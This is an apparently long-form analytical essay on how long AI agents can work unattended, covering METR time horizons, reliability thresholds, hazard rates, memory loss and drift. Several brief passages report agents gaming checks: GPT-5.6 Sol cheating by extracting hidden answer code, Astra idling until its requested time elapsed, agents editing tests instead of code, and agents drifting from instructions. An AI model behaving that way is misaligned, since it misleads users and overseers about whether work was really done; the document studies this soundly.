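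An agent that works four times as fast as a human would take about 250 hours, or more than ten days, to work through METR's thousand one-hour maths problems. If its 80% horizon is one hour and it starts each problem afresh, it will get about 800 of them right, and its accuracy won't decline over the ten days. A user who accepts 80% accuracy can therefore leave it unattended the whole time, but the agent isn't accurate enough, even on the first day, for a user who needs 95%.

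An agent with a long horizon can finish its work very quickly. With a 12-hour horizon and a speed ratio of 90, it would complete a task that takes a human 12 hours in eight minutes. It would be more useful than an agent that needs three hours for the same task, but to keep it busy, its user would have to assign new tasks more than twenty times as often.

You can also lengthen a run without making the agent better, just as slowing down a robot increases its neglect time. In response to Anthropic's claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran for 30 hours, a commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* points out that any model since GPT-3 could "work continuously" for that long if someone restricted the number of tokens it generated per hour. Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 113 minutes doesn't contradict the 30-hour claim. At a speed ratio of 4, a 113-minute task takes 28 minutes, and about sixty such tasks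 in a row would fill 30 hours.

### Seventy-three agents or three

Confusing human task time with running time can lead someone to overestimate how many agents one person can run. The robotics formula for this number, called fan-out, is one plus neglect time (how long an agent can work unattended) divided by interaction time (how long its user spends on it at each return). Suppose interaction time is 10 minutes. Using a 12-hour horizon as the neglect time gives 1 + 720/10, or 73 agents per person. If agents work four times as fast as humans, the running time is 180 minutes and the formula gives 1 + 180/10, or 19 agents. This still assumes that no agent needs attention before the end of a run. If agents need attention after 20 minutes, the result is 3.

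A person with 73 of these agents would take just over 12 hours to attend to each one once, and each agent would do 20 minutes of useful work in that time. She can attend to only six agents an hour whether she has three or 73, so the other 70 add nothing to her output. This assumes that the agents stop when they need help. If they carry on in the wrong direction, she'll also have up to 12 hours of bad work to sort out.

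Review can reduce fan-out further. If an expert has to check each of GPT-5's drafts before giving it another job, the neglect time is 4.5 minutes and the interaction time is 109 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 1.04. The expert can manage only about one agent, and a faster agent wouldn't change that.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) looked at 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. Six of them averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents at once, counting only periods when at least one was active. The seventh averaged at least 2.32. METR had by then estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours and 49 minutes, which the formula would convert to about 30 agents per person. The observed averages are much closer to 3 than to 30, but they don't prove that neglect times were short,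 because the staff may not have had more work to hand out.

Better agents should need fewer interventions, but their users' time may not fall by as much. Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who wrote the note on common misreadings of METR's work, argues that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, and each failure will take more human labour to fix. Suppose a project used to need 12 interventions of 10 minutes each, or two hours in all. If a better agent needs six interventions of 15 minutes each, its user still spends an hour and a half. If each takes 20 minutes, the user saves no time. Kwa doesn't give data on how fast repair times grow, so the size of this effect is unknown.

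He also says that turning horizons into a speedup would require measuring how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand when they use an agent on a task of a given length. METR's transcript analysis is a rough attempt at part of this. It divides the estimated time the work would have taken without AI by the time people spent working with the agent, and gets factors from about 1.5 to 13. These are not speed ratios, because they count only the time when the person is active, so a slow agent can score well if its user does other things while it runs. METR thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower, partly because people use agents for jobs they wouldn't otherwise have done.

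### Asking an agent to work for a set time

To keep an agent running for three hours, a user could tell it to work that long. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether agents follow such instructions. They took 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, in areas including programming, computer use and research, and removed the benchmarks' time limits. They ended each prompt with an instruction to work for a full period, ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted each task three times, and the requested time usually quadrupled from one attempt to the next. A timer outside the agent's environment recorded how long it ran, and a run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested time.

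GPT-6 Astra was on time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. Fable tended to run over when the requested time was shortest. When it was longest, Fable stopped early in 89% of runs, typically after about 30% of the requested time. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times as long, Astra ran about 12 times as long, Sol five times and Fable just under twice. Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need, although the requested time affected it more on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve.

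Ofengenden and Andriushchenko then swapped scaffolds on a subset of tasks to see whether the scaffolds were responsible. Fable was on time in 1 of 98 runs in Codex and 5 of 98 in Claude Code. Astra did worse in Claude Code than in Codex, but it still followed the request much more closely than Fable did in either.

An agent can end on time without working the whole time. In 11 of 49 on-time runs on agentic tasks, Astra was still making progress near the end or running a job it needed. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep until the time was up. A user who checked only the running time would count those 14 runs as complete successes. The sample is small and comes mostly from three benchmarks.

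Longer runs also usually didn't produce better results. For nearly two-thirds of tasks, the score was the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest, and it rose for only about a quarter. Some gains were large, though. On one computer task, Fable stopped at 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and reached 100% when asked to work for an hour.

The agents were also poor at predicting how long they would take when given no time request. All three gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median running times were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Sol's forecasts were too high 83% of the time and typically wrong by a factor of 3.8. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) had earlier found that models overestimated their time on agentic tasks by a factor of 5 to 10. A user who returns at the forecast time will usually find that the agent has already stopped.

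Agents estimate their running time much more accurately after finishing a task, as long as they can see timestamps in their own logs. On 23 tasks, Sol's estimates were typically within 7% of the actual time. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the timestamps and other clues, the typical error rose to a factor of more than 5, mostly on short questions.

These results come from three agents, one wording of the instruction, and usually one run per request. Only four of the 222 tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether an agent can keep working for a whole day.

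## What changes between 50% and 80% reliability

A user who gives an agent a task at its 50% horizon should expect the agent to fail about half the time, however quickly it finishes. According to METR's figures, tasks have to be roughly five to ten times shorter for the agent to succeed 80% of the time.

### The horizon at any success rate

METR's success curve has two numbers for each agent, the 50% horizon h₅₀ and the slope b, and together they give a horizon for any success rate. Call the success rate the user wants q. Setting the curve equal to q and rearranging gives:

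b(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t) = ln(q / (1 − q))

The left side is the number of doublings between the task and the 50% horizon, multiplied by the slope. The right side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Solving for the task length t gives the horizon at success rate q:

h_q = h₅₀ × 2^(−ln(q / (1 − q)) / b)

At 50% the odds are even, so the logarithm of the odds is zero and the formula returns h₅₀. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and ln 4 is about 1.39, so the task has to be 1.39/b doublings shorter than h₅₀.

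On its original suite, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, which is 3.42 doublings, so b is 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41. With that slope, the formula gives a horizon for every other success rate too:

| Success rate | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
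| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

Only the first two rows are METR's, and the rest are extrapolations. Taken literally, the last row would mean that you couldn't count on Opus 4.5 for anything that takes a person ten seconds, which is absurd.

The same calculation gives slopes for other models. METR measured the first two models below on its original suite and the other two on version 1.1. tdko quotes the GPT-5 figures.

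| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Slope b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 | 0.41 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at least 5.2 | at most 0.59 |

All four ratios are larger than the factor of about three that a constant chance of fatal error per minute of work would produce.

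Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is more than twice GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon is only two minutes longer. On these figures, someone who needs 80% reliability would gain almost nothing by switching from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5. The two fitted curves cross at a task length of about 20 minutes, and GPT-5 has the higher predicted success rate on shorter tasks. GPT-5's 99% horizon would be 29 seconds, about four times that of Opus 4.5.

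### Why the top of the curve is unreliable

The agent that is better at four-hour tasks is unlikely to actually be worse at ten-minute ones. Much of the effect probably comes from how METR fits the curve.

A logistic curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. It predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of tasks and the agent manages 90%, the fit is very poor, and the easiest way to improve it is to make the slope shallower. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

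To show how large this effect can be, METR (2026) took Claude Opus 4.6's results, changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success, and refitted the curve. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. So an agent that did better than Opus 4.6 on some tasks and equally well on the rest would have received a lower headline figure.

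One remedy is to use the same slope for every model. Of the curves METR compared in that analysis, the shared-slope version best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian found the same on 11 of their 12 measures of predictive accuracy. With a shared slope, the ratio between the two horizons is the same for every agent, so the curves of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 would never cross. For Opus 4.6, the shared slope gives about 8 hours and 20 minutes at 50% and a little over an hour and a half at 80%, a ratio of about five. If you know only an agent's 50% horizon, a fifth of it seems a reasonable guess for the 80% horizon.

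Published 80% horizons are still only rough estimates. METR found that other reasonable curves could raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. Errors in the human completion times probably make the published figures about 20% too low, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no effect to 50%. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowers the 80% horizon of most recent models. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that success rates barely change as tasks get longer. A small error in those rates can therefore move an 80% horizon by many minutes.

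Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, goes much further, arguing that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. His Bayesian model lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which they certainly do, but an order of magnitude looks too high for the best agents. METR's alternative curves for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of two at 80%. Nguyen and Fithian also let difficulty vary among tasks of the same length, and their success curves for the strongest agents nearly matched the simpler ones.

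Kwa estimates in METR's note on common misreadings that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, while METR's whole suite has 228. The estimate is plausible because an agent that fails 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so even a perfect score would only just establish 99% reliability. The tasks would need to be varied because a narrow set could easily miss the kind that the agent fails in actual use.

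To measure a 99% horizon, the tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If 2% of them were broken or unfairly scored, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people on them reliably.

Cheating can distort the results even at reliability levels well below 99%. In June 2026, METR (2026) started to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested in its simple scaffold. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A scoring program may count such a run as a pass even though a user who delegated the job wouldn't.

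In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a chart based on 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. Commentators had worried that Mythos Preview "broke" METR's chart by exhausting its tasks, and he replies that there is plenty of headroom left at 80% success and more at 95%. He is right about the headroom, since Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about three hours is well inside the range of the task suite, while its 50% horizon is at the edge. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to show a similar trend to the ones it can measure, but a user couldn't infer from a similar trend how reliable an agent is today. Whether 50% is too low a bar depends on what the user stands to lose.

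### Running the same task again

If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, a user could pass 80% by running the agent three times. Two attempts would produce at least one success 75% of the time, and three would do so 88% of the time.

Attempts at the same task are far from independent. On tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With six fair coin flips per task, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result every time, compared with about two-thirds for GPT-5.

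Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs and the whole suite. They measured how often all of an AI's runs on a task had the same outcome, and found that this happened in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates that the fitted curve predicts, the figure would have been about 60%. The expected figure is that high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given AI.

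Suppose that GPT-5 has an even chance on each of the tasks with mixed results. The value of extra attempts is then much smaller than the coin-flip calculation suggests:

| Attempts | At least one success, independent attempts | At least one success, GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 63% |
| 6 | 98% | 66% |

Paying for more attempts can't raise the user's success rate above 67%, because the agent never solves a third of the tasks. If the first attempt fails, the second has only a one-in-six chance of succeeding, because the task is probably one the agent never solves.

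Even these gains depend on being able to identify the successful attempt. METR uses a scoring program for this, but users doing ordinary work usually have to read all the results. They can't rely on matching answers either, because on the tasks that GPT-5 never solves, several attempts might give the same wrong answer.

The consistency helps a user who repeatedly has the same kind of job. Under the same assumptions, if GPT-5 succeeds once on a task, it has a five in six chance of succeeding on that task the next time. She can therefore learn a lot about whether to leave the agent alone with the job in future by carefully checking a single trial. But the agent could still fail sometimes on a task that is "always solved", because the term only means solved in every recorded run, and an agent with a 90% chance of success has a 53% chance of passing six runs in a row.

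Some developers now report this sort of consistency directly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts on AA-AnalystAgent, a benchmark that tests work with real spreadsheets and reports. That result would imply a single-attempt success rate of 62.5% if Astra got each question either always right or always wrong, but 91% if every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent. A company that wants the same report every Monday, with nobody checking it, should care more about the five-attempt figure.

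### Half of peak performance

Robotics researchers have also measured neglect times at thresholds of 50% and 80%, but these are percentages of a robot's peak performance, so comparing neglect times with METR's horizons requires care. Crandall and Goodrich set their threshold at 50%. Elara, Calderon and Zhou (2011), in *Extended neglect tolerance model & human robot teams*, used 80%, up from 50% in their earlier work, for a service robot on an assisted-walking task. Their model also counts false alarms, and it predicted the robot's performance and its demands on the operator's attention better than the standard model did.

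These percentages measure how well a robot performs relative to its peak, whereas METR's measure how often an agent succeeds. A robot at 50% of peak may be moving toward its goal at half speed, in which case it will arrive late if nobody intervenes. An agent with a 50% chance of success either finishes the task or fails. If a robot's peak performance is already poor, its performance at 50% of peak is even worse.

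The two kinds of percentage are equivalent for Olsen and Goodrich's simple robot, whose average effectiveness is the share of robots still driving. Even there, raising the threshold from 50% to 80% has a much smaller effect than it has on a time horizon. With the stopping times in their example, an operator who accepts 50% can look away for 60 seconds, and one who requires 80% can look away for 47, about a fifth less. The same change shortens an agent's time horizon by 80% to 90%, because METR's success curve declines gradually across tasks from minutes to many hours long, whereas about two-thirds of the robots stop between 45 and 75 seconds after the operator looks away.

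### Working out the threshold from costs

A user can work out the success rate she needs from three quantities. Let S be the hours of her time that a success saves, R the hours she spends reviewing the result, and F the extra hours that a failure costs her. She pays for the review either way, so delegating the task saves time on average if:

qS − (1 − q)F − R > 0

Rearranging gives the break-even success rate:

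q > (R + F) / (S + F)

Suppose a success saves four hours, the review takes half an hour and a failure loses one hour. The break-even success rate is 1.5/5, or 30%. If a failure loses 20 hours, perhaps because someone has to rebuild a database the agent damaged, the rate rises to 20.5/24, or about 85%.

Opus 4.5's curve predicts 53% success on a four-hour task. Delegating such a task saves the user a little over an hour on average if failures waste little of her time, but loses her nearly eight hours if they waste a lot. So a 50% success rate can be enough to make an agent well worth using, and an 80% rate can be too low, depending on how much time a failure wastes.

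The user with the expensive failures might try giving the agent only tasks on which it succeeds 85% of the time. For Opus 4.5 that means tasks of about 14 minutes, but a 14-minute task can't save her four hours, and the half-hour review alone takes longer than doing it herself. Shorter tasks help only if the other costs shrink with them. If the review always takes an eighth of the task length and a failure always costs five times the task length, the break-even rate stays at 85% and she can delegate tasks of up to 14 minutes. If a failure costs only a quarter of the task length, the rate stays at 30% and the limit is about 20 hours. (The 20 hours should be taken loosely, since METR's original suite had little data on tasks that long.)

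The calculation also assumes that the review catches every failure. Suppose she loses one hour to a failure if she catches it and 20 if she doesn't. If her review catches 90% of failures, she loses an average of 2.9 hours per failure and needs a success rate of 49%. If it catches half of them, she needs 76%. If she skips the review to save the half hour, she needs 83%. She loses little by leaving an agent alone while it works if she can check the result well afterwards, provided the agent can't do lasting damage during the run.

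Kwa says that tasks where reliability is critical and the result is hard to verify can need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. In the example with four hours saved and half an hour of review, the break-even success rate reaches 98% when a failure loses the user about 170 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. Users cannot tell from any published time horizon whether an agent meets that standard.

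The same formula can be used to decide when to stop retrying. After GPT-5 has failed once on a task near its horizon, its chance of succeeding on a second attempt is about 17% under the assumptions above. Because that is below 30%, the user would do better to take over the job than to rerun the agent unchanged, even when a failure has minor consequences. A retry makes more sense if she can give the agent something new, such as an explanation of what went wrong.

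### Success rates on real research work

OpenAI's figures for its own researchers allow a rough check on how quickly success falls with task length outside a benchmark. In October 2026, its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Task length doubles between the two bands, so the drop corresponds to a slope of about 0.46, which is within the range of METR's slopes. The March figures, 23% and 13%, give a steeper slope of 0.69.

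If the October slope also held for shorter tasks, the agents' 50% horizon on this work would be a little over two hours and their 80% horizon about 15 minutes. The 80% figure is far below the three hours METR measured for Mythos Preview, and it fits Naam's argument that 80% horizons on real work are much shorter than forecasts based on METR's chart predict. But a curve through two points is weak evidence, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved.

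In these data, the type of task matters more than its length. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a model's training and 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of jobs building environments for training and evaluation and 25% of jobs writing code to run and serve models. With a break-even rate of 30%, a researcher should delegate the monitoring and the questions and do the other two types of work herself. With a break-even rate of 85%, she shouldn't delegate any of the four.

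## How performance changes over the course of a long run

METR's success curve falls as tasks get longer, but it doesn't show whether an agent gets worse as it runs. Each point on the curve summarises separate runs on tasks of a given length, and each run is scored only as a pass or a fail. An agent might fail eight-hour tasks because it makes more mistakes in the sixth hour than in the first. It might make mistakes at a steady rate and have more time to make them. Or long tasks might more often require something the agent can't do at all. Any of these would produce a falling curve, but they call for different decisions about when to check on the agent.

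### A half-life for agents

The simplest assumption is that the risk is steady. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate: given no fatal error so far, the chance of one in the next minute of work is the same at every point in the task. A fatal error is one that makes the whole task fail, and a minute of work means a minute of a skilled human's time. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so an agent would have a half-life, equal to its 50% time horizon h₅₀. Its chance of success on a task of length t would be:

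S(t) = 2^(−t / h₅₀)

The reasoning is that a long task is a chain of subtasks and the agent has to get every one right, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing one eight-hour day of work but a 25% chance of completing two, so working a second day doesn't give it a 16-hour horizon.

If a user's concern is whether the agent has made a fatal error yet, the same formula gives a neglect curve, like the one for the robot that drives until it reaches a rock. Take an agent with a 12-hour horizon that works four times as fast as a person:

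| Chance of no fatal error so far | Human work completed | Time on the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 3 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 2 minutes 37 seconds |

A user who accepts a 20% chance that the run has already gone wrong can leave it unattended for about an hour, but a user who accepts only a 1% chance can leave it for less than three minutes. The average time until the first fatal error is 4 hours 20 minutes, longer than the three-hour half-life because a few runs go on for a very long time without one.

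A constant hazard also means that an agent's chance of making a fatal error in the next hour doesn't depend on how long it has already worked. If it starts with an even chance of getting through three hours without a fatal error, then after three hours without one it still has an even chance of getting through the next three. A good first hour would therefore be no reason to check less often afterwards.

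This conversion only works if every failure comes from an error made during the run, the agent can't fix that error, and the error spoils all the work after it. An agent working through a thousand unrelated maths problems doesn't meet the last condition, because a wrong answer to one problem doesn't affect the others.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and found that they fit about as well overall as METR's own curves, though they have one adjustable number instead of two. He called the evidence suggestive because he hadn't done a formal statistical comparison. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in those data, the exponential formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, reasonably close to METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

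People didn't fit the formula. METR's human baseliners had a half-life of about an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% on six-hour tasks and 0.4% on 12-hour ones. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% for 12 hours, but that is the figure for six hours.) The baseliners' actual success rate on 12-hour tasks was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve might combine people of very different ability.

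The formula doesn't fit later agents well either. It predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but METR measured 27 minutes. METR's curve-fitting method probably exaggerates this gap, but even the fit with a shared slope gives 80% horizons that are about a fifth of 50% horizons, while the formula predicts about a third.

A mix of feasible and infeasible tasks could produce the whole gap without any change in the hazard during a run. Suppose Opus 4.5 can't do 16% of the tasks at any length, perhaps because they need a skill it lacks, and has a constant hazard with a half-life of 6 hours 26 minutes on the other 84%. Its overall success rate is then:

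S(t) = 0.84 × 2^(−t / 386 minutes)

This gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, matching METR's measurements. The 80% horizon is so short because the infeasible tasks account for 16 of the 20 percentage points of failure that the threshold allows. On the feasible tasks alone, the 80% horizon would be just over two hours.

The 16% is an invented figure, and real tasks don't divide so neatly, but GPT-5's mostly all-or-nothing results on tasks near its horizon suggest large differences between tasks. Checking every 20 minutes won't help a supervisor whose agent can't do the job at all, but if the agent can do it, she can leave it for longer than its published 80% horizon suggests.

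### Does the risk rise or fall?

Ord has since given up the constant hazard. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, which survival statisticians use when risk may change over time:

S(t) = exp(−(t / s)^k)

Here s sets the overall timescale, and k determines whether the hazard falls (k below 1), stays constant (k equal to 1) or rises (k above 1) as the task goes on. When k is 1, the curve is Ord's original one. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

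If k really were 0.6 within a run, a user could worry less about failure as the run went on. An agent with a 12-hour horizon that had completed 12 hours of human work would have a 70% chance of completing another 12, compared with 50% under a constant hazard. The risk would be highest near the start, so an early check would catch more failures than a late one.

But a curve fitted across different tasks can't establish this. In the example with 16% infeasible tasks, the hazard is constant within every feasible task, yet the combined curve looks like that of an agent that often fails immediately and then becomes less likely to fail. Ord had pointed out in a footnote to his original paper that averaging over tasks of different difficulty would have this effect.

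*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that when an agent's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, a mix of tasks with constant hazards and a mix with rising hazards can each reproduce METR's curve exactly. The published figures for GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all meet that condition. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same curve.

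Zhao learns more by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant within each task, even if some tasks are riskier than others, an agent should pass the same one-hour task twice in a row about as often as it passes a two-hour task once, because the total risk is the same. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour of a two-hour task is riskier than a fresh first hour, so two passes at one hour would be as common as one pass on a task somewhat shorter than two hours. If the hazard falls, the matching task would be longer than two hours.

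For the strongest agents in METR's version 1.1 data, the typical match was about 1.4 hours, which suggests a rising hazard. Zhao found no AI model with a clearly falling hazard. In the older data, all five of the strongest agents pointed to a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, since runs launched together might agree because of a shared technical fault. Zhao also cites a separate analysis in which requiring agents to succeed on four out of four attempts shortened their 50% horizons by a factor of about 2.4, compared with the factor of 4 that constant hazards would produce.

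The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker than these results suggest. In the newer data, the estimates for nine of the ten strongest agents pointed to a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none clearly did when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed with people. The method assumes that short and long tasks have the same spread of difficulty. It also treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task that continues for another hour, which nobody can check without running the same task at several lengths. Long tasks might instead be harder from the first minute. The preprint is new, and Zhao used AI tools for much of the mathematics and coding but reports having checked the results.

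METR's data provide no good evidence that an agent becomes safer the longer it runs, and only tentative evidence that it becomes more dangerous. Finding out requires observing agents during their runs.

### Errors that carry forward

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) measured accuracy at each step of 10,664 runs in which nine models worked through synthetic tasks, such as keeping several account balances up to date. On the long runs, agents got 58% of the steps right in the first third and 44% in the last third. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it.

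The decline could occur without the rising hazard that Mittal infers from it. The hazard is the chance of a fatal error given none so far, but these averages include runs that had already gone wrong. Suppose an agent has a constant 3% chance at each step of making an error that spoils every later step. Over 30 steps, its average accuracy would fall from about 85% in the first ten to 46% in the last ten, even though the hazard stayed the same.

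There are other reasons to treat the paper cautiously. It has a single author, and the models include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are years behind current agents. In its most realistic task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, and none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. But the model that did best with 16 links succeeded less often with four, so the results are noisy. The paper's projections to longer tasks also don't follow from its formula. A 61% chance of getting each step right gives a 2% chance of getting eight right in a row, but the paper reports 42%.

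It is still plausible that errors compound. If an agent uses the wrong data format in one file, it will soon have written code in ten others that depends on that format, and every further hour of work makes the mistake take longer to fix. The agent can also make the problem worse by treating earlier mistakes in its transcript as examples of how to proceed. Zhao suggests separating these effects by running the same task at several lengths and deliberately inserting errors to measure directly how often agents recover.

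How long an agent can run depends heavily on how often it recovers from its mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake every 30 minutes on average. If it never notices its mistakes, it lasts half an hour on average. If it repairs 90% of them, one in ten is fatal, so the average time between fatal errors is five hours. Repairing 95% doubles that time to ten hours, even though the agent makes just as many mistakes.

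Automatic tests are especially useful on long runs because a test that fails straight after a bad edit alerts the agent while the cause is still easy to find. Kwa and colleagues found that even the newer agents they tested struggled in environments without clear feedback. An agent with a thorough test suite may therefore have a much longer neglect time than the same agent writing a strategy document, where no test fails when it makes a bad assumption.

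Tests catch only errors in what they cover, though. An agent can also fix the wrong thing, for example by changing a test instead of the code it checks. A user who relies on tests during a long run needs to keep at least some of them where the agent can't edit them.

### Lost context and false notes

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. On a long run, the instructions, commands and outputs eventually exceed it. The scaffold then has to drop old material, replace it with a summary, or store it somewhere the agent can search. Each method can lose something the agent will need later.

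*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) measured these losses with a benchmark called AgingBench. An agent works through a long series of separate sessions, on tasks such as planning software or managing someone's diet and budget, and answers questions about earlier sessions. The main experiments covered 50 sessions, and others ran up to 200. The researchers kept the underlying model fixed and varied the memory system, which let them see where information went missing.

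These are results at session 50 for four ways of keeping memory, all using the same model, gpt-6-luna:

| Memory system | Facts missing from memory | Drop in accuracy on facts still in memory | Outdated answers about changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history with a search tool | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| Running summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Repeatedly consolidated memory | 97% | 17 points | 4% |
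| Notes the agent manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% |

Summaries lose facts because the system has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. Keeping the raw history avoids this, but similar entries pile up, and the search tool increasingly returns the wrong client's budget or last month's version of a plan. With the raw history, accuracy fell 37 points for both gpt-6-luna and the much older GPT-4o-mini, because neither could use a passage that the search hadn't returned. When the agent wrote its own notes, the better model lost far fewer facts, 9% for gpt-6-luna compared with 76% for GPT-4o-mini.

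The failures are hard for a supervisor to spot. As competing facts accumulated, agents seldom declined to answer and more often gave someone else's value. When the researchers turned the questions into tasks, such as drafting an email that depended on a remembered detail, most of the failed drafts looked complete. Agents asked the user for the missing information in only a minority of the wrong replies, so waiting for an agent to ask for help is a poor way to detect memory errors.

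AgingBench doesn't show how long one continuous run can last. Its 50 sessions contain only about 122,000 tokens, and a strong model that could see the entire history answered nearly all the direct questions. Much of the loss therefore came from the memory systems, and an agent that can fit the whole job in its context window will avoid that part of the loss. Even with the full history, models did badly at working out unstated facts, such as how many times a value had changed. An agent that needs such a count should update it as it works.

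Routine maintenance, such as a model update, can also damage a long-lived agent's memory. In one setup with a consolidated memory, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model at session 30, and by session 50 the agent had lost an additional 64% of its stored facts compared with an identical agent that kept its original model. Search-based memories were almost unaffected. An agent that runs for weeks may well have its model updated partway through, so it's worth testing what it remembers before and after the change.

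Clearing the context can also help, if the agent keeps good notes. *Is this machine playing?* left agents on a simulated island for 30 hours and restarted them every hour. It then tested what they had learned by giving each agent a fresh hour on the island and a specific goal. Eight of the 13 agents with 30 hours of notes built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of 13 agents with no notes. On another goal, the agents with notes got an average of 10.3 objects onto the highest point, compared with 3.5 for those without.

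An agent can improve over a long run. Deleting every mention of one technique from an agent's notes cut the number of towers it built from six to two but didn't change its scores on the other goals. This is strong evidence that the improvement came from the notes.

But notes also preserve mistakes. One agent had wrongly recorded that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. It was among the weakest tower builders in its group until the researchers deleted the entry. Another never wrote down how to jump onto platforms and never stood on one in 30 hours. Agents rarely deleted anything they had written. Restarting an agent every hour clears a confused conversation but leaves false beliefs in the notes, which the agent rereads after each restart. Asking the agent to recheck old entries, or having someone read the notes occasionally, would address this more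 directly than another restart.

### Drift and bad early choices

Some unattended jobs consist mostly of waiting. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents eight such jobs, including sending a daily news digest and warning of events likely to move a prediction market. The agents worked through weeks of replayed news, prices and social media posts. The simulated clock moved forward only when an agent chose to wait, so four weeks could pass with relatively little work. The study used eight fairly cheap models because the strongest ones would have exhausted the budget.

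One agent built on Claude Haiku was instructed to send a digest every day. It did so properly for a week, then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day. Another agent missed notifications because it decided on its own to wait for more comments before sending them. Both are cases of drift, where an agent's behaviour moves away from its instructions. The scaffold always kept the instructions in context, even when it discarded older history, so losing them can't be the whole explanation.

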